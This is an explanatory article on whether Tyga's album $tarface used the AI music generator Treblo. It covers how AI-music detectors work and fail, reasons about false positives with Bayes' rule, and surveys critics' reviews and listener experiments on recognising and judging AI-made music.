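Tremblay ran *$tarface* through the detector the week of Pitchfork's review. Gazetteer SF's *Tyga’s ‘$tarface’ is full of the AI Fenix Flexin used* quotes him as saying that most of the tracks were "probably or very likely" made with Treblo. It also uses the stronger phrase "almost certainly" for a large part of the album, but Gazetteer SF published no count, list of tracks or scores showing how many songs fell into each group.

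The site itself also ran one song, the opening track "Spinning in Circles", through the detector, which identified Treblo as the likely source with "medium confidence". "Rubberz" had scored higher on the same tool.

The detector didn't confirm AI use on some of the other tracks. Tremblay said this was because human material, such as Tyga's real voice or parts people played, makes the detector less reliable. He suggested that artists were using AI to make a kind of demo, then turning it into human-made music.

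This explanation is plausible, and it is generous to Tyga because it accepts that the voice on the album is real, even though the man offering it has a product to promote. But it counts a hit as Treblo and a miss as Treblo plus a human, so no result could count against the claim that the team used Treblo throughout. The simpler explanation for a miss is that the track contains no Treblo audio, or too little to matter.

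Tyga left unclear whether the generated sounds are on the record or whether musicians replayed them. If a guitarist learns a generated solo and plays it, the new recording has none of the program's traces. So if the positive results are correct, at least some of the program's own audio went into the finished album.

Other links between the two records make Treblo a more likely candidate. Tyga and Fenix Flexin share a label, Empire, and were previewing their joint song "Lavi$h" in early June. By then, somebody on Fenix's side had apparently already used the program, and a producer could easily have told Tyga's side about it. Empire's chief executive, Ghazi Shami, had said in January that anyone in the music business who didn't use AI would be at "a severe competitive disadvantage", according to Gazetteer SF. His remark shows that he favored using AI, but not that Empire gave its artists any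 particular program. Tremblay said Treblo and Empire had no connection beyond introductory conversations after Medasin's video.

The similar sound is weaker evidence than the personal links, because both men could have adopted a 1980s style independently. Fenix had talked in January about completely changing his sound. Diep points out that the singer Tory Lanez had already made a retro album under an alter ego, *Alone at Prom*, so the idea was available to any rapper.

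### What detectors pick up

Many detectors of AI-generated music first turn audio into a spectrogram, an image that shows time from left to right, frequency from bottom to top, and loudness as brightness. A neural network of the kind used to classify photographs then learns from labelled examples to tell which spectrograms come from generated audio.

Some of the traces a detector learns to recognize come from the generator's decoder, which builds up the waveform in layers. Researchers at the streaming service Deezer have shown that a common type of layer leaves regularly spaced peaks in the spectrum. If the last layer turns each incoming value into eight, at a final rate of 44,100 a second, the incoming values arrive 5,512.5 times a second, so faint peaks can appear at 5,512.5 hertz and its multiples. UChicago News' *Is that song AI-generated?* describes a browser extension called Quicksilver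 that checks whatever music is playing for inaudible artifacts of this general kind, mainly those left by Suno and Udio.

*What AI-Music Detectors Actually Detect*, a June 2026 preprint by Bordovský on the engineering site engrXiv, tested how well such detection methods work on unfamiliar material. It used 13,503 tracks, cut into about 210,000 three-second segments. The AI tracks came from twelve generators, including Suno, Udio and MusicGen, and the human ones from two large music collections. Segments from the same song never appeared in both the training set and the test set, so the network couldn't do well just by recognising a song. Its accuracy was about 96% on new tracks from generators included in its training.

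The network did much worse outside that set. It rated a song from Google's Lyria 3, which it had not been trained on, as 100% human. Its training data covered Suno's versions 1 to 3.5 and version 5.5, but it rated a song from version 4 as 76.8% likely to be real. Bordovský also tried a network that other researchers had trained on large amounts of music. That network rated the Suno song as 83.7% AI but still classified the Lyria song as human.

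These are single songs, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often each failure happens. But they show a weakness that Treblo's detector should mostly avoid, because Treblo can generate as many training examples as it needs from every version of its own model, and the detector only has to recognise that model's output.

Another experiment in the same preprint is more relevant to anyone whose music a detector flags as AI. Bordovský passed a real recording through Encodec, an audio codec that uses neural networks to compress and rebuild sound, and changed nothing else. A detector trained to recognise Encodec's traces correctly flagged the result at 99.8%. The general detector also classified it as AI, at 97.7%. Several of the generators in its training set used decoders of this kind, so it had apparently learned to associate their traces with AI music.

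So a detector can correctly identify how software rendered the sound but still misidentify who made the music. This test used one recording, and Bordovský calls the project exploratory, but the mechanism makes sense. Stereogum notes that many ordinary studio tools are starting to use AI. If one of those tools rebuilds audio with a neural decoder, a detector might label a real guitar performance as generated.

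It is uncertain how much this threatens Treblo's results, because another of Bordovský's findings favours the company. The Encodec detector flagged almost nothing from Suno, Udio or even MusicGen, which uses a different version of Encodec. If traces are that specific, an unrelated studio effect is unlikely to resemble Treblo's. But a tool trained on Treblo's output may have learned something broader, such as a glossy synth sound that Treblo often produces, and a 1980s pastiche made without Treblo could then trigger it.

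AI music detectors often learn the wrong thing. Bordovský's earlier *Detecting AI-Generated Piano Music with a Spectrogram CNN* found that a small detector succeeded partly because of quirks in how the recordings had been collected. *The AI music arms race* compared several detectors on a much larger set of 30,000 full tracks, 10,000 from an established collection of human music and 20,000 from users of Suno and Udio. A routine change to the audio files misled the commercial detector in that comparison.

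Companies usually report much better figures from their own tests. ACRCloud, which sells audio recognition software, says its detector correctly identifies 99.70% of Suno's songs and 97.70% of Treblo's, and wrongly flags 0.08% of human recordings. These figures may be accurate for ACRCloud's test recordings, but they don't show how the detector would do on a record like *$tarface*, where somebody sings over generated parts and an engineer mixes the two.

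### Generated backing or generated song

By Tyga's account, *$tarface* is neither human-created nor fully AI-generated, and most detectors aren't built to describe such a record. ACRCloud's detector labels a song "ai_generated" if the estimated probability of AI is at least 50%, and "human" otherwise. Pex's *Check if a song is AI generated with Vobile’s AI Song Detector* defines success as correctly labelling a song either human-created or fully AI-generated.

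A perfect Treblo detector could correctly flag any song that contains Treblo audio. That would include a song Treblo generated entirely, even the voice, a song in which a man sings over a Treblo backing track, and a studio recording with a 12-second Treblo guitar solo.

The confidence level might help distinguish a song with an AI-generated solo from a fully generated one, but interpreting it requires knowing how the detector combines its evidence. In a three-minute song, a 12-second solo fills four of the 60 three-second segments. If the detector scores those four at the maximum of 1 and the rest at 0, then averages them, the song scores about 0.07 and looks human. If it reports the highest score instead, the song gets 1, the same as a fully generated one. Tremblay's comment that human parts throw the detector off suggests something closer to an average, though he didn't explain the method.

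On that assumption, the results cast some doubt on Tyga's account. If human singing lowers the score and most of the album still came out as probable Treblo, the generated parts are likely to be prominent in most of the songs. A few synth lines and an occasional solo seem too little to produce that result, unless the synth lines run through whole tracks. The examples he gave VIBE were '80s synths for part of a song and a guitar solo, so whether his account fits the results depends largely on how many other parts were made the same way.

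The results don't contradict Tyga's position, which NPR's transcript summarises as no generative AI in the vocals or songwriting. A real voice over a Treblo backing track could produce every result that Gazetteer SF reported. A detector that works from traces of the decoder also can't identify who composed a melody. If Treblo had generated a melody and Tyga had re-sung it, the vocal would be an ordinary recording of a man singing.

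Testing the voice and the backing separately would be more useful. AI Musicpreneur describes a detector from the Los Angeles startup RTM Audio that does this, flags a song as AI only if both measurements agree, and sends uncertain cases to a person. If Tyga is telling the truth about *$tarface*, the backing would look generated on some tracks and the vocals on none, so the detector wouldn't flag any of the songs as AI. The two separate measurements would therefore be more informative than the final verdict.

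### From a flag to a probability

Stereogum and The Verge report different false positive rates for Treblo. Stereogum quotes the company as putting the rate "below 1 in 10,000", while The Verge gives less than 1 in 1,000, citing a Treblo blog post. The company may have changed the figure or published one for each of two confidence levels, or one of the outlets may have made a mistake.

Either way, the rate answers a different question from the one people usually ask. It is the chance that the detector flags a song made without Treblo. What a listener wants to know is the chance that a flagged song was made with Treblo, and that also depends on how common such songs are and how many of them the detector catches. Bayes' rule combines the three:

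P = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

- P is the probability that a flagged song contains Treblo audio.
- p is the prior, the probability before anyone runs the test.
- d is the detection rate, the share of Treblo songs that the detector flags.
- f is the false positive rate.

Assume that 5% of the songs people test were made with Treblo and that the detector catches 80% of those. Both numbers are invented for the example. Out of 10,000 songs, 500 are from Treblo and the detector flags 400 of them. The other 9,500 produce the false alarms, and their number depends on f:

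| False positive rate | Treblo songs flagged | Other songs flagged | Probability that a flagged song is from Treblo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 400 | about 1 | 99.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 400 | about 10 | 97.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 400 | 95 | 81% |
| 1 in 20 (5%) | 400 | 475 | 46% |

The disagreement between Stereogum and The Verge over the false-alarm rate hardly matters, since a flag would be strong evidence at either rate. But if the real rate for music like *$tarface* were closer to 5%, a flagged song would be slightly more likely to be a false alarm than to be a Treblo song.

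The prior for *$tarface* should be higher than 5%, though. Tyga has admitted using some AI program, and he had recently worked with an artist whose own record very probably contains Treblo audio. With a prior of 30%, which is again only a guess, a flag raises the probability that the album contains Treblo audio to about 87%, even at a false positive rate of 5%. Someone with very little trust in the detector could still reasonably conclude that it does.

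### Medium confidence, and ten tracks by one team

Gazetteer SF's own result for "Spinning in Circles" came with medium confidence, and Treblo's stated false-alarm rate may not apply to results at that level. A detector produces a score, and its maker sets the thresholds between confidence levels. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms, so a company that wants to advertise a low rate has an incentive to quote the rate for its top level.

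Interpreting a medium result requires knowing how often Treblo songs and other songs score in that band. If 10% of Treblo songs and 0.5% of other songs get a medium score, that score is 20 times as likely for a Treblo song. It would then raise a prior probability of 5% to about 51%, and a prior of 30% to about 90%. Songs that mix real singing with a Treblo backing might get medium scores more often than pure Treblo songs, which would make the result stronger evidence for the sort of record Tyga describes. The actual strength of the evidence is unknown without Treblo's figures for the medium band.

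The rate also depends on which recordings the company tested. If they were all by human musicians, the test didn't measure how often the detector mistakes another generator's output for Treblo's. This could matter because Diep wrote that Tyga had admitted using Suno. If the team used only Suno, every Treblo hit on the album is a kind of false positive that a test on human music can't reveal.

AI detections on several tracks of one album don't necessarily remove these doubts. The album has ten tracks, so "most" means at least six. If each track had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of six or more would be about 1 in 360,000, assuming that a false alarm on one track didn't make others more likely.

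But the tracks aren't independent. They share a singer and a 1980s style, and probably many of the same synthesizers, effects and mixing habits. If something about that sound causes a false positive on "Freezing", it will probably cause one on "Affection" too. In the extreme case, the ten tracks amount to one test, and the chance of a false positive for the whole album is still 5%. The real situation is presumably somewhere in between, so six hits are stronger evidence than one, but by much less than the multiplication suggests.

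### Treblo's interest in the answer

Treblo benefits if people believe that its program made famous records. Gazetteer SF reports that the company had only four employees in August, and a chart hit gave it publicity that a company that small could hardly have bought. Tremblay called the success of "Rubberz" exciting. He found Pitchfork's score for *$tarface* "hilarious" and said the review would bring the album more visibility. He had little reason to look hard for false positives before talking to a reporter, though this doesn't mean he misreported the results.

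Stereogum and Gazetteer SF both ran songs through Treblo's detector themselves, so Tremblay can't have invented the scores for those songs. Because both used the same tool, their results don't independently confirm that it is accurate. Treblo may also have better evidence than a detector score, though Tremblay cited only the detector. If the company keeps records of what its users generate, it could search them for the synth parts on the album.

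The Verge describes the detector as open source, so outsiders can test it without relying on the company. They could start with music made before Treblo existed, such as synth-pop from the 1980s and *Kyoto*, the album Tyga sang in 2018. If the detector flagged several of those songs as containing Treblo audio, its results for *$tarface* would be very weak evidence. If it flagged none of a few hundred, Tyga's voice and the style he was imitating would be unlikely explanations for the *$tarface* results.

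## How reviewers and other artists judged the album

Most critics who reviewed *$tarface* disliked it. The harshest was Drew Millard, who gave it 0.0 out of 10 in the American online music magazine Pitchfork. His review was out by 12 August, within a week of Tyga's admission that he had used AI, so Millard knew about the AI when he wrote it. At least one critic reviewed the album before the admission, and liked the synths but disliked the singing.

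### Millard's review

Some of Millard's complaints would apply no matter how Tyga had made the album. In *Tyga's AI-Assisted Album Earns Zero-Star 'Pitchfork' Review*, Cowen quotes him calling it "smug and complacent" and comparing the experience of hearing it to a film by David Cronenberg, a director known for body horror. Nygaard (2026), in the Danish newspaper report *For første gang i 20 år*, adds that Millard heard a fake British accent on one song, though Tyga is from Compton and plays a Miami antihero. According to Nygaard, Millard described the music as synth-pop and disco thrown together by someone who had apparently never listened to a record in either style.

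Other complaints are about AI itself. Millard called the album "slop pop", after the common insult for low-quality AI-generated material. TMZ's *Tyga's $TARFACE Album Gets Rare 0/10 Pitchfork Rating For Using A.I* (2026) quotes his verdict that "Its very existence has made the world a worse place." He presumably meant the example it sets when a well-known artist releases music made this way, since plenty of albums are dull and derivative without making the world worse. Nygaard considers AI the review's main criticism.

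Millard also hinted that AI had done more than Tyga admitted. TMZ reports that he pointed to a lack of "human breath" and to similarities with "Rubberz". Nygaard says the breath is missing from a chorus. This bears more directly on Tyga's claim to have sung all the vocals than anything else Millard noticed, but it is weak evidence. Engineers often cut breaths out of pop vocals, especially in choruses built from several layered takes, and Apple says some of the songs use a vocoder, which would disguise any breaths that were left. Music generators can also produce breaths, because they learn from recordings of people who breathe. Raw vocal takes would be much better evidence either way.

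He also tried a music generator. He wrote that he wasn't saying AI had generated the record, only that he "was personally able to generate a song that sounded exactly like" it. His song was about a critic trying to review a Tyga album. Like Medasin's imitations of "Rubberz", it is weak evidence of how Tyga worked, because it shows only what a generator can do. The joke works better as criticism. If a reviewer can get an equivalent song from a prompt, there isn't much on the album that only Tyga could have made, and that would be a fair complaint even if people had played every note.

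### The first 0.0 for a new album by one artist since 2006

Before *$tarface*, Pitchfork had last given 0.0 to a new album by a single artist in October 2006, when it reviewed *Shine On* by the Australian rock band Jet. It gave the same score in 2007 to *This Is Next*, a compilation of indie songs by various bands. Gazetteer SF therefore calls *Shine On* the last "non-compilation release" to get the rating. Cowen's headline calls Tyga's score the lowest in 19 years, which is also right because it counts the compilation.

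Both of those earlier zeros reflected more than the quality of the songs. The review of Jet's *Shine On* consisted only of a video of a chimpanzee urinating into its own mouth. Scott Plagenhoef, a Pitchfork editor, explained in 2024 that to the magazine's writers the album represented how rock had "curdled into a set of lazy signifiers and posers". Other critics thought the album was decent, and the British magazine NME gave it 7 out of 10. Pitchfork objected more to the business behind the compilation *This Is Next* than to the bands on it.

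NPR host Rob Schmitz asked Alex Suskind, Pitchfork's news director, whether the magazine's 0.0 for *$tarface* was a statement or a number it had arrived at by adding things up. In the transcript on Interlochen Public Radio, Suskind says that he works on news and doesn't really touch the reviews, but guesses that it was "a little bit of column A, column B". He adds that with a 0.0, Pitchfork is making a statement about the album "and what it represents at the moment".

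Suskind had no part in the review, so his explanation is a colleague's interpretation and shouldn't be taken as the reason for the score, but it fits the line about the world being a worse place. If he is right, the 0.0 is a poor measure of how the songs sound. His answer implies that Millard would have given the same album more than zero if it had used hired synth players, though nobody can say what the score would have been.

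Suskind said the music struck him as "sort of bad video game music" when he first heard it. Schmitz, who had just played "Affection", thought it sounded like many songs from the 1980s. Suskind also said that Tyga clearly hadn't put much effort in, though effort is hard to judge by listening, since people can work hard on a bad record.

### Opinions from before the admission

Ratings Game Music's *$TARFACE & Tyga* appeared on the day of release, six days before the VIBE interview, and doesn't mention AI. The reviewer gave the album a D-, but the marks for individual songs are more favorable, ranging from 2.5 to 4.5 out of 5 and averaging exactly 3. "Affection" got the highest mark, although the reviewer ranked it second to "Gave U Racks", which got a 4. The grades are clearly imprecise, and the written comments are more informative.

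One reviewer praised the production but criticized the singing. The synths and "cinematic textures", the reviewer wrote, did "a ton of heavy lifting" and made the album feel "authentically nostalgic while still sounding fresh". Without that production, the reviewer would have turned the album off after the first verse of the opening track. The reviewer thought Tyga's voice sounded like karaoke, and like "a fragile robot" on "Time Is Currency", but found several melodies catchy and gave him credit for taking a risk.

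If Tyga's later account of the synths and vocals is true, the reviewer found the partly AI-generated element authentic and compared the human element to a robot. One review can't establish much, but it suggests the generated parts were good enough to pass as human-made in the finished mix, at least to a listener who wasn't looking for them.

Apple was more favourable. In an editorial note, it wrote that Tyga pulls off the character with "a good deal of panache", and compared "Time Is Currency" to Madonna's "La Isla Bonita" and "Powdered Dreams" to Bananarama's "Cruel Summer". These comparisons are hard to reconcile with Millard's remark that whoever made the album had never listened to such records, unless the resemblance came from AI. The note is undated and doesn't mention AI, so Apple may have written it before or after the admission. Apple also streams the album, and such notes are closer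 to promotion than to criticism.

### Opinions from after it

Eric Diep wrote about the album in his newsletter after the VIBE interview. He had heard it on a long drive from Oregon to Texas, and enjoyed it enough to play it again on the way. He called it "mindless listening", partly as praise, because he was tired and it gave him half an hour of escape. He wondered whether Tyga was drawing on Vietnamese New Wave, a 1980s Californian scene influenced by synth-pop and eurodisco, as a tribute to his late mother, who was of Vietnamese descent.

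Diep also called the album hollow and "the first AI slop album of the year". Using AI because it was quicker than paying a musician made the music "feel disingenuous" to him, and he thought it undermined Tyga's talk of creative freedom. He ended by recommending *Rebirth*, the rock album by Tyga's former mentor Lil Wayne, because that reinvention was "100% him". Diep objected to what using AI for the synths suggested about Tyga. He didn't say they sounded worse once he knew their origin, so his objection is compatible with liking the record as driving music.

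Jaša Bužinel reviewed the album in the Slovenian weekly Mladina on 18 September (*Tyga/$TARFACE*, 2026). For part of the review he deliberately set the ethics aside, arguing that the problem then becomes simpler because the music sounds bad. He found it one-dimensional, without depth, breadth or dynamics, and heard none of the vision of Michael Jackson, Prince or Rick James in it. He thought critics would keep rejecting AI music until it offered something new, such as styles nobody had heard before.

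That standard is hard for a deliberate 1980s pastiche to meet, with or without AI. Bužinel's complaint about dynamics is more specific, but engineers can flatten the difference between loud and quiet when they mix and master any record, so flat dynamics don't show that AI generated the parts.

Bužinel said it hardly mattered whether the voice was real, because either way it reminded him of an insecure covers singer at a high-school battle of the bands. He may have dismissed the question too quickly. Music generators learn largely from professional recordings and usually produce confident singing, so an unsteady vocal is slightly more likely to come from a person. Ratings Game Music's reviewer also heard Tyga holding back and sometimes sounding bad. Their comments slightly support Tyga's claim that he sang the album himself, but the missing breaths Millard noted weaken it about as much.

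### What a critic's ear can establish

A review is direct evidence of how a record sounds to an attentive listener. If several critics independently find the arrangements flat, many other people probably will too. But these critics weren't entirely independent. Bužinel used the phrase "slop pop" five weeks after Millard had, and by then the 0.0 score was international news.

Reviews are much weaker evidence of where the sounds came from, particularly when the reviewer has read the admission. Such a critic might, for example, call the album lifeless 80% of the time if AI had generated most of the music, and 70% of the time if AI had supplied only a few synth lines and solos. These numbers are invented, but a similarly small gap is plausible because a critic who expects AI will tend to hear it. Someone who thought the two cases equally likely should then raise their estimate of the first only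 from 50% to about 53% after reading such a review.

The album's style adds to the difficulty. Machine-like timing, glossy synths and heavily processed voices might make a critic suspect a music generator, but they are also common in early-1980s synth-pop. To show that they could hear the difference, critics would need to judge *$tarface* alongside similar records made without AI, not knowing which was which. None of these reviewers did that. Ratings Game Music's review comes closest to an opinion formed without knowing about the AI, though fans had been guessing about it since June and the reviewer may have seen their guesses.

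### Doja Cat and Tyga's replies

The best-known criticism from another musician came from the singer and rapper Doja Cat. She said nobody had asked her about Tyga, but he "is a penis for making an AI album." According to mxdwn, she made the remark on a livestream on 12 August and had worked with Tyga on two songs. XXL's *Doja Cat Calls Tyga a Penis for Releasing an AI Album* reported that the video surfaced the next day.

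Doja Cat objected to the AI and said nothing about the songs. She had her own reasons for disliking the technology. Complex's *Doja Cat Declares Tyga 'a Penis' for Making AI-Assisted, Critically Panned Album* recalls that when supposed leaks of her music circulated online in June, she told fans that they were AI and that "None of it is me." She didn't accuse Tyga of imitating a singer without her consent, which is a different matter from generating a guitar solo. Her phrase "an AI album" could describe either an AI-assisted record or a fully generated one.

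Tyga laughed when *TMZ Live* played him the clip. He said he loved her but she had "made a demonic album", without saying which one. He claimed not to know what Pitchfork was, adding, "All I know is the devil uses a pitchfork." The magazine's founder took the name from a tattoo on Tony Montana, the main character in *Scarface*, so Pitchfork and $tarface are named after the same film. Complex reports that Tyga also appeared to answer the review on Instagram by quoting a 2008 Kanye West verse.

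According to TMZ, Tyga also said that AI didn't worry him because his 15-year record proved he was better than anything a machine could create. That may reassure him, but it doesn't help the guitarist his team didn't hire.

Cowen contrasts Tyga's position with that of the singer SZA, who in June called musicians who support this kind of AI "disgusting". She had just learned that hundreds of her songs had been used to train AI models. Her comment came before the album, so it is evidence of the mood among musicians rather than a response to Tyga. His label, Empire, did not immediately respond to Gazetteer SF's request for comment, nor did his representative to NPR's.

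Tyga still appeared on another artist's album after the controversy. Elibert (2026), in *Jhené Aiko Earns First No. 1 Album With 'Westside Whimsy'*, lists him and Kendrick Lamar among the guests on the R&B singer's September album. Aiko may well have recorded the song with Tyga before August, but she kept it on the album.

### Sales

No outlet appears to have published a sales or streaming figure for *$tarface*. Nygaard wrote on 13 August that it had not reached any American chart. Ratings Game Music's *Biggest First Week Billboard 200 Debuts of 2026* (2026) ranks albums by units, which combine sales with streams converted into album equivalents. In mid-August the smallest debut on the list was 33,000 units, and *$tarface* wasn't on it. If the list is complete, the album had fewer than 33,000 units in its first week. Ariana Grande's *petal*, released on the same day, had 295,000.

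The reviews and the admission came too late to explain that opening. The US chart week runs from Friday to Thursday, so the album's first week ended on 6 August, the day of the VIBE interview, and the Pitchfork review came later. Suspicion about AI could have put some listeners off earlier, but "Rubberz" faced the same suspicion and reached the Hot 100. Tyga had also missed the main US album chart in 2015 with *The Gold Album*, before music generators like these existed.

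The review may even have helped the album by publicizing it, but only weekly streaming numbers would show whether curious people then played it.

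## Whether listeners can tell, and whether they mind

Tyga argues that listeners will either like the songs or not, however he made them. Experiments by psychologists and economists can test that idea better than reviews can, because they tell only some listeners where a recording came from. In these experiments, most people are bad at identifying AI music by ear. Many also rate a recording lower, or are less keen to replay it, when told AI made it. The effect is often small, and some studies don't find it.

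### Telling AI songs from human ones

One of the most careful listening tests comes from the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil. In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) played people pairs of songs, one from Suno and one by a human musician, and asked which was AI. They took the Suno songs from Reddit posts made between July 2023 and February 2025. The human songs came from a collection of independent artists released in 2019, before Suno existed.

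The study was a randomized crossover trial, so each person went through both conditions in random order. Each listener heard two randomly matched pairs of songs, often from different genres, and two pairs from the same genre that a computer model rated as very similar. To check that people were paying attention, the researchers added a fifth pair, which combined the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony with a song whose first line says it isn't human.

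After the checks, 308 listeners remained. When they identified one song in a pair as the AI song, they were right 53% of the time on random pairs, which is no better than guessing, and 66% of the time on similar pairs. On similar pairs with lyrics, they were right 75% of the time.

These percentages overstate how well listeners did because they exclude answers that both songs were AI, that neither was, or that the listener couldn't decide. Those answers were always wrong and made up 43% of the total. When they are included, listeners were right about 34% of the time. Someone who flipped a coin for each song separately would be right 25% of the time.

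Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that similarity itself makes AI easier to spot. This is plausible, because a listener comparing two rock songs can ignore the style and concentrate on the voice or the mix. But there were only ten similar pairs, and they contained different songs from the random pairs, so a few unusually easy songs could produce the same gap. In the team's main statistical model, which allows for some pairs being harder than others, an effect of similarity that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

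Playing an instrument seems to help. In the same model, people who had played for more than ten years had about 3.5 times the odds of a correct answer as people who had played for less than one. In a simpler version of the model, the figure was 1.7, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Formal lessons had no clear benefit. Knowing about AI music services roughly doubled the odds.

Other studies find less of an advantage for musicians. Rigole, Lingelbach and colleagues (2025) played 12 tracks to 57 students and social media users, and the musicians among them were about as accurate as everyone else. Chang and Jing (2026), in *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, tested 71 people with musical training on 18 short melodies. A composer had written some of them, a small program trained on his songs had generated others, and he had revised the program's output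 for the rest. The listeners identified 45% of the human melodies, where guessing among three answers would give 33%, and did about as well as chance on the other two kinds. Melodies alone are a hard test, though, because listeners have no singing or production to judge by.

### Deezer's 97%

The most widely quoted figure comes from the French streaming service Deezer (2025), which has a stake in it. Deezer announced that 97% of people can't tell fully AI-generated music from human music, after the polling firm Ipsos tested 9,000 people in eight countries. Each person heard three samples of rock, two from AI software and one from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). Ross (2025) writes in *97% of people “can’t tell the difference” between AI and human-made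 music* that participants had to say which samples were fully AI-generated, and that 97% "failed".

If passing meant getting all three samples right, the 3% pass rate is oddly low. Listeners who couldn't hear a difference and guessed at random would have passed one time in eight, or 12.5%.

A likely explanation is that most listeners assume music is human unless something sounds wrong. If they called each sample human 80% of the time, regardless of its source, their chance of identifying both AI samples and the human one correctly would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 3.2%. If so, the test measured listeners' assumptions as much as their ability to hear a difference. It also used only three samples in one genre, so the 97% can't be a general figure for how well people can identify AI music.

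Deezer says in its press release that it is the only streaming platform so far to detect and clearly tag fully AI-generated music. Those tags are more valuable if listeners can't recognize such music themselves. This may explain why the company chose the most dramatic way to state its result, though it doesn't make the result false.

A record like *$tarface* should be harder to judge than any of the fully generated songs in these tests. Rigole and colleagues found that listeners had the most trouble with tracks that people and AI had made together. In the Brazilian study, listeners commented on the voice, the sound and technical matters more often when they answered correctly. If Tyga sang everything himself, his voice offers no clue that AI was used, and the generated parts are synths, which sound artificial anyway. The reviewer who praised the album's synths before the admission may not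 have been mistaken, and any mistake would have been easy to make.

### The same music under two labels

Listeners may mind that AI was used in a song even if they can't tell by listening. To test this, researchers have everyone rate the same recording, but tell some people that AI made it and others that a person did. Any difference in the ratings then comes from the label.

He and Sun (2026, *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*) review 18 listener studies, including label experiments by teams led by Shank, Ansani, Dunham and Chia. More recently, Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026, *When Music is Made by AI*) ran three studies with German-speaking participants, the last two of them experiments, and Wu and Holmes (2026, *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*) examined whether listeners imagined a story while the music played.

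| Experiment | Listeners | Music | What an AI label did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shank and colleagues, 2023 | 136 to 399 in each of five experiments | Human-made classical and electronic excerpts | Lowered liking for classical music, with no consistent effect on electronic |
| Ansani and colleagues, 2025 | 120 | Classical piano performances | Lowered liking, perceived quality and engagement |
| Dunham and colleagues, 2025 | 50 and 372 | The same music with either origin | Lowered appreciation and emotional intensity |
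| Chia and colleagues, 2025 | 64 | Eight AI-generated pop songs | No general penalty, and higher positive emotion |
| Friedrichsen and colleagues, second study | 425 | AI-generated electronic dance music | No lower ratings |
| Friedrichsen and colleagues, third study | 1,248 | Pop and electronic dance music | Lowered willingness to pay and to listen again |
| Wu and Holmes | 300 | Short piano pieces, half of them AI-generated | Fewer imagined stories, and less engaging ones |

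In Wu and Holmes's study, labelling music as AI-made had a small effect. Listeners imagined a story for 57% of the pieces labelled "Human" and 50% of those labelled "AI". On a six-point scale, they rated how engaging the stories were at 3.42 for the "Human" label and 3.23 for the "AI" label, a gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Whether AI had actually composed the piece made no clear difference.

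Suspicion alone may have the same effect. In an earlier study by Wu and Holmes, 99 people heard six unlabeled pieces, all by human composers. The more strongly they believed that a person had written a piece, the more likely they were to imagine a story. The cause could run in the other direction, since a piece that prompts a vivid story might seem more human. But if suspicion does dull the experience, fans who had been guessing about Tyga's use of AI since June may have enjoyed the album less even before he confirmed anything.

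The third study by Friedrichsen and colleagues is the most useful for *$tarface*, because it varied both who had made the song and whether listeners knew. Those who didn't know slightly preferred the AI songs and would pay as much for them as for the human ones. Listeners who were told a song was AI-made were less keen to hear it again and would pay less for it. According to the three economists' paper, *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026), pop listeners accounted for most of this drop.

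The lack of a penalty for electronic dance music fits Shank's results. People already expect electronic music to involve machines, so an AI label may surprise them less. *$tarface* has the synths of electronic dance music and the singing of pop, and these experiments don't show which would matter more. The personal story Tyga attached to the album probably makes it more like pop.

Chia's study in Singapore is the main exception, because it used pop and found no penalty. Hedrih (2025), in *An “AI” label fails to trigger negative bias in new pop music*, lists happiness, interest, awe and energy among the feelings that listeners rated higher when they thought the songs were AI. With 64 people, the study could easily have missed a penalty as small as the one Wu and Holmes found. A missed penalty wouldn't explain the higher ratings, though, which may reflect curiosity about a new technology.

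### Enjoying a song and endorsing it

Part of the disagreement may come from whether researchers question people before or after they listen. Edelblum and Poe (2026), in *Liking Without Endorsing*, found that people expected to enjoy AI music less than human music, but that the gap shrank once they had heard it. University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music* (2026) reports that 88% of participants said they preferred human music in the abstract. Within 60 seconds of pressing play, they rated an AI song as highly as the same song with a "human-made" label, but they were still 15–25% less willing to endorse it, including by replaying or sharing it.

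Poe's explanation is that people like AI music but "don't want to be seen liking it". Embarrassment would explain the sharing, but it explains the replays less well, since most people listen to music alone. Some listeners may have enjoyed the song and still not wanted more music like it.

These results give Tyga's position some support. If people judge a song by its sound while it is playing, many who reject an "AI album" on principle might enjoy listening to "Affection". But a musician needs people to come back to a song and recommend it, and the penalty persists for both.

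### Partial use and the artist's reputation

Most of these experiments describe the music as made either by AI or by a human, but Tyga says neither is true of *$tarface*. The experiment closest to his claim is in a University of Groningen bachelor's thesis, *On the AI Composer Bias in Music Appreciation* (Valens, 2025). Valens played 80 people the same pop song, which Suno had generated from ChatGPT lyrics. One group read that a British singer-songwriter had composed all of it, another that she had written the lyrics and used AI to make the music, and a third that she was a virtual musician created by AI.

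The all-human version scored 3.34 out of 7, the fully AI version 2.58 and the mixed version 2.27. Only the mixed version scored reliably lower than the human one, and the small difference between the mixed and fully AI versions could easily be chance. Listeners did not appear to give the songwriter credit for writing the words.

That is discouraging for Tyga, but the evidence is weak. The groups averaged fewer than 30 people, recruited largely through the researchers' own contacts, and none liked the song much. The description also credited AI with all of the music, while Tyga admits to using it for some synths and guitar solos. A fairer test would add a version in which AI supplied only a solo.

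When AI enters the process may also matter. *Better Late Than Early*, a preprint covering 12 experiments with 5,272 participants, found that people consider creators less creative when they use AI suggestions at the start of a project rather than at the end. Tyga's example of needing synths for part of a song puts the AI late in the process, as does Fenix Flexin's remark about not knowing the app until the mix. Treblo's chief executive theorizes that artists generate a kind of demo and then re-make it, which would put the AI first. If the preprint is right, both rappers gave the account that listeners judge more kindly, though it may still be true.

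A long career doesn't seem to protect an artist's reputation when their use of AI is disclosed. *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they've collaborated with AI* (Carnevale, 2026) describes an experiment in which everyone heard the same piece of video game music. Some believed that the Oscar-winning film composer Hans Zimmer had written it, and others that a first-year student had. Telling them that the composer had worked "in collaboration with AI technology" damaged both reputations, though people assumed that Zimmer had relied on AI less than the student had. Tyga may get some of the same benefit from his 15 years of hits.

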